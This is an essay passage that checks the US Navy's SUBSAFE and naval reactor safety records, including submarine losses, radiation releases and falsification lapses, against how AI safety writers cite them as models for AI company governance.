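Whether compliance protects anyone also depends on what the process requires. If a company can release a model unless somebody proves it dangerous, staff can follow every step and still repeat the Challenger decision. SUBSAFE puts the burden of proof on those who want to sail, because a missing record is enough to stop certification. Barkett and colleagues do not mention the Navy, but they recommend nearly the same rule for AI, under which a model would advance to wider use only on positive evidence of safety.

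All three of the paper's cases are failures, chosen for the quality of their records on the grounds that organizations that have not failed withhold such documentation. But the Columbia board learned enough about Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE to compare specific practices with NASA's. The paper's positive models are the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently, and an anonymous system through which aviation staff report problems. Both help other organizations learn, but neither operates anything dangerous.

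Studying only failures may make the mechanisms look more predictive than they are. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 hazardous organizations suffers a disaster and that all of those show the four mechanisms. If half of the other organizations also show them, only about 2 per cent of organizations with the mechanisms will have a disaster. If 1 in 20 of the others do, the figure is about 17 per cent. Three disasters cannot show how common the mechanisms are in organizations that avoid disaster.

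Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every industry it covered: oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They take this as a sign that the problem is common to organizations under competitive pressure. The finding also suggests that the mechanisms are widespread, which would make it less alarming to find them in an AI company.

The submarine programme has faced some of the same pressures. In a U.S. Navy article from around the 55th anniversary of the Thresher's loss, Yurso, whose career the sinking had affected, worried that pressure to cut costs and build faster was tempting people to take shortcuts. He added that success makes complacency more hazardous. Barkett and colleagues find both mechanisms in the Challenger case, and Yurso recognized them from inside an organization with a good record.

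Barkett and colleagues admit they have no proof that drift is under way. Departures of safety researchers and revisions of safety policies would look much the same if companies were simply learning. They propose telling the two apart by coding successive versions of each policy. Changes that follow new safety information would point to learning, and looser wording after a competitor's move would point to drift. Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its pledge to pause is an obvious case to code, although one revision cannot establish a pattern.

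### Old lessons for a technology that is not so new

*Unsafe at any AUC*, by Joshua Kroll and three co-authors, appeared in July 2026. AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a model performs on a test. Kroll and his co-authors reject the premise that AI is too novel for established ideas about safety to apply, and name earlier work by Yudkowsky among their examples of that mistake. They concentrate on harm from systems in use and set aside extinction by future systems.

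The six "unlearned lessons" that Kroll and his co-authors list overlap with Barkett and colleagues' mechanisms. Organizations underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, are always in a hurry, discourage bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and leave operators to take the blame. Kroll and his co-authors also examine a success, the site reliability engineering that large internet companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate and delay new features once a service exceeds that limit. Leaders can usually override the limit, but companies deliberately make that difficult. The practice shows that technology companies can restrain themselves. It is less reassuring about harm to outsiders, which may not cost the company money as an outage does. Kroll and his co-authors expect regulation to be necessary where safety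 conflicts with a company's interests.

Kroll and his co-authors use the Navy as an example of constant rush. They write that the only ship covered by SUBSAFE that the Navy has lost in an accident was the Scorpion, after Cold War pressure had cut short its overhaul. But the Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men on board, was not SUBSAFE certified. WHRO (2023), a Virginia public broadcaster, reported this in an article quoting Nancy Leveson, the safety researcher whose book Kroll and his co-authors cite for their claim.

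Their point about haste may still hold. An article from the Naval Submarine League cites the historian Mark Bradley, who describes the Scorpion's last overhaul as the cheapest in US naval history and thinks the Navy probably lost the submarine because it failed to absorb the Thresher's lessons. The Navy maintains that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss. If Bradley is right, urgency sent a submarine to sea without the programme's full protection, rather than defeating the programme itself. That is a better warning for AI companies tempted to make exceptions for an important release.

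Kroll and his co-authors also respond to Perrow's warning that added safeguards can cause accidents. Following Leveson, they argue that a new control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. SUBSAFE's diagrams of which parts keep the sea out are something like such a model. They leave open whether Leveson's method will work on AI systems that developers specify through examples instead of written procedures. On that question they are closer to Yudkowsky and Soares than their criticism suggests, since both arguments depend on how well anyone can describe the inside of an AI system.

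Their naval comparison fails all four tests. They state SUBSAFE's purpose but describe none of its practices, do not explain how the programme prevents accidents, and conclude nothing from any difference between a submarine and an AI system. Chernobyl, their other example of a rush culture, would support the same lesson without the Scorpion.

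## How well the Navy's record supports the claims made for it

Kroll and his co-authors wrongly counted the Scorpion among the submarines that SUBSAFE covered. Most other writers on AI who cite the Navy quote its figures fairly accurately, but some conclude more than the figures support. A "safety record" can refer to four kinds of event: the loss of a submarine, an accident in a reactor, a release of radioactivity, and a lapse in which people skip or falsify required work. SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors have both had lapses while the official count of reactor accidents and lost certified submarines stayed at zero.

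### Submarine losses before and after 1963

Scharre's figures come from Sullivan, who counted 16 non-combat losses between 1915 and 1963 and one since then, of a submarine that was not SUBSAFE-certified. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the 16 losses killed 454 submariners. At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines between 1963 and 2003.

Luck probably doesn't explain the difference. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the probability of *n* losses when *m* are expected is *m*ⁿe⁻ᵐ/*n*!. With 13.3 losses expected, the chance of one or none is about 1 in 40,000. The Navy's submarines therefore became much safer, but this calculation does not show why.

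The size of the gap depends partly on what counts as a loss. Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, notes that some submarines sank before the Navy commissioned them or after it retired them, and that salvage crews raised others and returned them to service. Cox, who directs the Navy's history office, lists the cases without giving a total. His list includes 18 submarines that sank or ran aground by accident while in commission and away from the pier, from 1915 through the loss of the Thresher. Six of those losses happened during the Second World War. At that rate, the Navy would have expected 15 more by 2003, or ten if the wartime cases are left out. The Naval Submarine League counts 76 American submarines lost to all causes, including combat, which is more than a tenth of those the Navy ever commissioned.

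The choice of years matters more, because only three of the 18 losses came between the end of the war and April 1963: the Cochino, the Stickleback and the Thresher. At that rate the Navy would have expected about seven losses in the next 40 years instead of 13. Roughly half of the improvement that people tend to credit to SUBSAFE therefore happened before the programme existed, though a rate based on three accidents is very uncertain. The Navy also went more than 11 years, from December 1927 to May 1939, without losing a commissioned submarine by accident, and it had no such programme then.

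Yearly losses also depend on the size of the fleet. If each submarine were equally likely to have an accident, a fleet half the size would lose half as many. Submarines changed too. Early ones had gasoline engines that exploded and batteries that gave off dangerous gas. Diesel submarines had to come up regularly to run their engines, which put them in the path of other ships, while nuclear submarines can stay below for months. Longer dives may also have made flooding at depth a greater danger, in which case comparing yearly losses would understate what SUBSAFE achieved.

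### Losses that SUBSAFE could have prevented

Sorting Cox's 18 losses by cause shows how many fall within SUBSAFE's purpose of keeping water out and getting the submarine back to the surface.

| Cause | Submarines lost, 1915–1963 | Within SUBSAFE's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with another vessel | F-1, O-5, S-51, S-4, Stickleback | Mostly not |
| Running aground | H-1, S-36, S-27, S-39, Darter | No |
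| Flooding, hull failure or a failed deep dive | F-4, S-5, Squalus, O-9, Thresher | Yes |
| Electrical fire and battery explosions | Cochino | No |
| Unknown | R-12, S-28 | Possibly |

More than half of the lost submarines hit something. Better navigation or less time on the surface would have helped them more than pipe inspections. Only five losses clearly involved the kind of failure SUBSAFE addresses, or seven counting the two unexplained ones. At that rate, the Navy would have expected four to six such losses between 1963 and 2003, and the chance of having none would be between about 1 in 65 and 1 in 340.

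That is still good evidence of improvement, but it is weaker if the baseline starts in 1945, because the Thresher is then the only relevant loss in nearly 18 years. At that rate, the Navy would have been expected to lose about two more submarines by 2003, with a 1 in 10 chance of losing none. Cox confirms that the Navy had lost no fully certified submarine by 2018, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 23. Rare accidents also seldom happen in quick succession, so any comparison that starts just after a disaster favours whatever reform the disaster prompted.

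The better argument for SUBSAFE comes from the bad pipe joints that inspectors found on the Thresher. A yard that has to find, fix and record every substandard joint removes a known way for a submarine to sink. That argument holds even though experts still dispute why the Thresher sank. Cox reports that some acoustic specialists doubt that flooding came first, because a leak at that depth would have made a noise that is absent from the recordings. SUBSAFE also improved submarines' ability to surface, which would have mattered whatever stopped the reactor.

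### The Scorpion and accidents that sank nothing

The Scorpion was not SUBSAFE certified, but the record does not establish whether certification would have prevented its loss. Sullivan testified that the evidence pointed to causes SUBSAFE would not have mitigated. Cox is more cautious. The court of inquiry, which finished before searchers found the wreck, listed a torpedo accident first among the possible causes but reached no firm conclusion. A second group of analysts, who had photographs of the wreck, could not determine the cause either. Cox puts the chance that a Soviet submarine sank the Scorpion at about zero.

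The loss of the Scorpion, which lacked full certification, strengthens the case for SUBSAFE only if Sullivan is wrong. If he is right, a certified submarine could have been lost in the same way, and other precautions, such as safer torpedoes, would deserve some of the credit for the lack of such losses since.

The Navy also had serious accidents after 1963 that do not appear in a count of sunken submarines:

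- In September 1969 the diesel submarine USS Chopper lost electrical power and plunged until its bow was 1,011 feet down, although its test depth was 400 feet. It returned to port, but the strain had damaged the hull so badly that the Navy retired it within days.
- A fire on USS Bonefish in 1988 killed three of the crew, and the Navy did not attempt repairs.
- USS Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese fishery training ship near Hawaii in 2001 and sank it, killing nine people, four of them high school students. The submarine was demonstrating an emergency surfacing.
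- USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed in 2005. One sailor died and 25 were injured.
- A shipyard worker started a fire on USS Miami in 2012. Repairs would have cost more than $700 million, so the Navy scrapped the submarine.

The San Francisco is the most favourable case for SUBSAFE, because the submarine reached the surface despite severe damage to its bow. In the Greeneville accident, the kind of emergency manoeuvre that had failed the Thresher worked, but the victims were on another ship, which SUBSAFE was not meant to protect. AI companies could leave a similar gap if they certified only that their own systems were sound and ignored the people those systems might harm.

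### Reactor accidents and radiological incidents

In their 2018 War on the Rocks article, McLemore and Jimenez credit the nuclear fleet with more than 6,200 reactor-years "without a single radiological incident". A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. Their figure is too low for 2018. The National Nuclear Security Administration gave 5,900 on a web page archived in 2009, and Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), the Navy's official overview, gives more than 7,600 as of December 2024. The total grew by about 110 a year between those dates, so it had probably reached about 6,900 by 2018.

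Their wording is the larger problem. The official overview makes a narrower claim, that there has never been a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed human health or the environment. The Navy does have "radiological incidents", which are one of its own reporting categories. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) explains that any failure to follow a written procedure word for word is a "deficiency", as is anything in radiological work that someone could have done better. More serious deficiencies are "incidents", which senior headquarters staff and the director of Naval Reactors review.

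As work improved, the Navy widened the definition of an incident to include ever smaller faults, so that the reports would keep driving improvement. Mueller and colleagues therefore say that counting incidents cannot measure performance over time. For comparison, they use an Energy Department rule that requires an investigation board if someone receives at least 10 rem of external radiation in one occurrence, which is twice the federal limit of 5 rem a year for workers. No event in the programme has ever met that threshold.

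Arnold's remark about "zero" incidents is therefore wrong as the Navy uses the word "incident", and right only about serious accidents. It also obscures how Naval Reactors kept lowering the threshold for reporting so that staff would always have something to report. This is one of the more useful practices for an AI company to copy, because a company that aims to report no incidents gives its staff a reason not to report them.

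Even if the Navy has had no accidents in 7,600 reactor-years, the usual statistical method rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above roughly one accident per 2,500 reactor-years. At that rate, the 97 reactors the programme operated at the end of 2024 would have an accident about once every 26 years. The true rate may be far lower, and engineers have design reasons to think so, but the operating record alone cannot establish it. The calculation also treats reactors from the 1950s as being as safe as today's.

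The claim of "no reactor accident" can also leave out disasters in which a reactor played a part. The Thresher's reactor apparently shut down without damage to its fuel, so the sinking is not in the official count of reactor accidents, but the loss of propulsion contributed to the crew's deaths. A shutdown that makes a reactor safe can endanger the ship, and McLemore and Jimenez worried that the same could happen with AI systems in battle.

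### Releases and doses

The Navy releases some radioactivity every year and publishes the amounts. Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026), in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships*, report that all the Navy's nuclear ships and support sites together have released less than 0.002 curies of long-lived gamma radioactivity within 12 miles of shore in each year since 1971. They say this is less than the natural radioactivity in the harbour water that a single submarine displaces. Releases farther out have been no more than 0.4 curies a year since 1973. These figures exclude tritium, a weakly radioactive form of hydrogen. The Navy releases less than 200 curies of it a year, almost all far from land.

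The two sunken submarines also leaked. Surveys found cobalt-60, a radioactive metal from the cooling systems, in the sediment around both wrecks. The highest concentration in 1998 was less than a tenth of the sediment's natural radioactivity. The surveys found no sign that fuel had escaped from either reactor, or that plutonium had leaked from the two nuclear torpedoes on the Scorpion. These results fit the Navy's careful wording that no release has caused harm, but they would contradict a claim that there were no releases at all.

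The official claim about releases does not cover the doses that workers receive on the job, which have fallen a great deal. The programme's total dose in 2025 was about 2 per cent of the 1966 peak, although the Navy now operates 17 per cent more nuclear ships, and no worker has received more than 2 rem in any year since 1980. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University followed 372,047 shipyard workers from 1957 to 2011 and found that radiation workers had a slightly lower death rate from cancer than their colleagues. They also found that shipyard workers, whether or not they had handled radioactive material, had more asbestos-related disease than the general population, a harm that no claim about reactor safety covers.

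Compensation claims are harder to interpret. The exposure report lists 1,902 claims for radiation injury over the programme's history, of which officials granted 73. Most awards came from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which also considers other factors, such as whether the injury arose during military service. The Navy considers all 73 unjustified. In 2020 it found that its data on veterans were incomplete, and correcting them added 43 awards to the total. Since 2023 it has left new veterans' claims out of the table because it thinks the department grants them without scientific grounds. In 2025, the department received 1,640 such claims and granted 128. The Navy's view is supported by the low doses involved, which were below 1 rem over a lifetime in 89 per cent of those 2025 claims. Even so, the Navy decided which claims to include in a report on its own record.

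### Lapses in discipline

The Navy itself found SUBSAFE's best-documented lapse. Sullivan testified that it ordered a review of the whole programme in 1984. Audits then found discrepancies within the certification boundary, and several SUBSAFE components failed or caused incidents. After the Challenger accident made the effort more urgent, a group of senior engineers concluded that past success had made people complacent and that staff had begun to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements. The lapse was visible in the audits and component failures but not in the loss record, because no certified submarine sank in that period.

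In 2007 the Navy discovered that sailors on the attack submarine USS Hampton had skipped daily checks of the reactor's water chemistry and falsified the records to hide it. According to press reports at the time, a routine examination near the end of the submarine's deployment exposed the falsification. The Navy removed the commanding officer and said the reactor had never been in danger. The checks that the crew were supposed to make on one another had failed, and the examination caught the false entries only after they had gone on for about a month.

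In 2014 a sailor at the Navy's nuclear training site in Charleston, South Carolina, refused an offer of answers to a qualification exam and reported it. Investigators found that instructors had been sharing answers for at least seven years, which inspections had missed until the sailor's report, and the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors. Rickover's successors credit selection and training for much of the programme's safety, so the cheating affected one of its main safeguards.

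The third case most undermines the claims made for SUBSAFE. Bradken, whose foundry in Tacoma, Washington, cast steel parts for submarine hulls, agreed in 2020 to pay $10.9 million to settle a US government case. Its former director of metallurgy later pleaded guilty to fraud. Prosecutors said she had falsified strength and toughness tests for more than 240 batches of steel from 1985 to 2017. A colleague noticed altered test records in 2017.

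SUBSAFE relies on objective quality evidence, and here someone had invented the evidence. An inspector who compares a signed record with a requirement will approve a false record if its numbers meet the requirement. The fraud seems to have lasted so long because reviewers checked the documents without repeating the tests. The fraud also changes the meaning of the claim that no certified submarine has been lost, since the Navy certified some submarines partly on false test results. Nobody reported a hull failure caused by the steel. The safety margins in the design may have compensated, or the false results may have concerned conditions that the submarines never met. The case suggests that an auditor should rerun some of an AI developer's safety tests and not just read the reports.

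These cases do not show that the naval programmes are worse than others, because an organization that investigates and punishes its own staff will have more known lapses than one that does not. But the Charleston and Bradken cases lasted for years, so a quiet period in either programme is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### The Soviet and Russian record

Scharre used Soviet and Russian accidents to argue that the US submarine force is unusual, and Cox's list supports him on the difference in outcomes. From 1968 to 2000, seven Soviet or Russian submarines in service sank: K-129, K-8, S-178, K-429, K-219, K-278 and the Kursk. The US Navy lost only the Scorpion in those years. Another Russian submarine sank in 2003 with nine people aboard while being towed to a scrapyard. Cox gives no fleet sizes or days at sea, so his list can't be used to calculate accident rates. However, the two rates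 would be equal only if Soviet and Russian crews had operated about seven times as much as American ones.

The comparison with Soviet and Russian submarines is more useful for judging Naval Reactors than SUBSAFE. In May 1968 a radiation leak from the experimental liquid-metal reactor on the Soviet submarine K-27 killed nine of the crew, and other Soviet submarines had already had serious leaks. The American programme has had no comparable deaths, and its preference for conservative designs is a plausible reason. Of the seven Soviet and Russian sinkings, fires caused three, a torpedo explosion destroyed the Kursk, and a collision sank S-178. Only the loss of K-429, which sank on a test dive in 1983, clearly resembles the accidents that SUBSAFE is meant to prevent.

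The United States and the Soviet Union differed in their submarine designs, their industry and their treatment of people who reported bad news, so comparing their safety records cannot show which American practice made its submarines safer.

### What the public record cannot settle

Cox limits his list to accidents "in the public domain", but the count of American losses is probably complete, because a sunken submarine is hard to conceal for long from families, shipyards and other navies. Outsiders can also check for radioactive releases near shore. The Environmental Protection Agency has surveyed American harbours itself, and its results matched the Navy's.

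Outsiders know much less about what happens inside the programmes. They do not have the findings of SUBSAFE audits, the number of near misses, the hours submarines spend at depth, or the contents of the incident reports that reach the director of Naval Reactors. They would need the hours to calculate a proper accident rate, and the near misses to tell how close the programmes have come to disaster.

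Independent reviewers have examined parts of the programme. In 1983 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health examined radiation controls at the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine and judged the chance of unreported accidents extremely small. In 1991 the General Accounting Office, which investigates the government for Congress, finished a 14-month review of the programme's Energy Department sites and found that its laboratories measured and reported radiation exposure accurately. Both reviews are more than 30 years old, and neither conclusion concerns how crews operate reactors at sea, which was the subject of the USS Hampton's falsified records.
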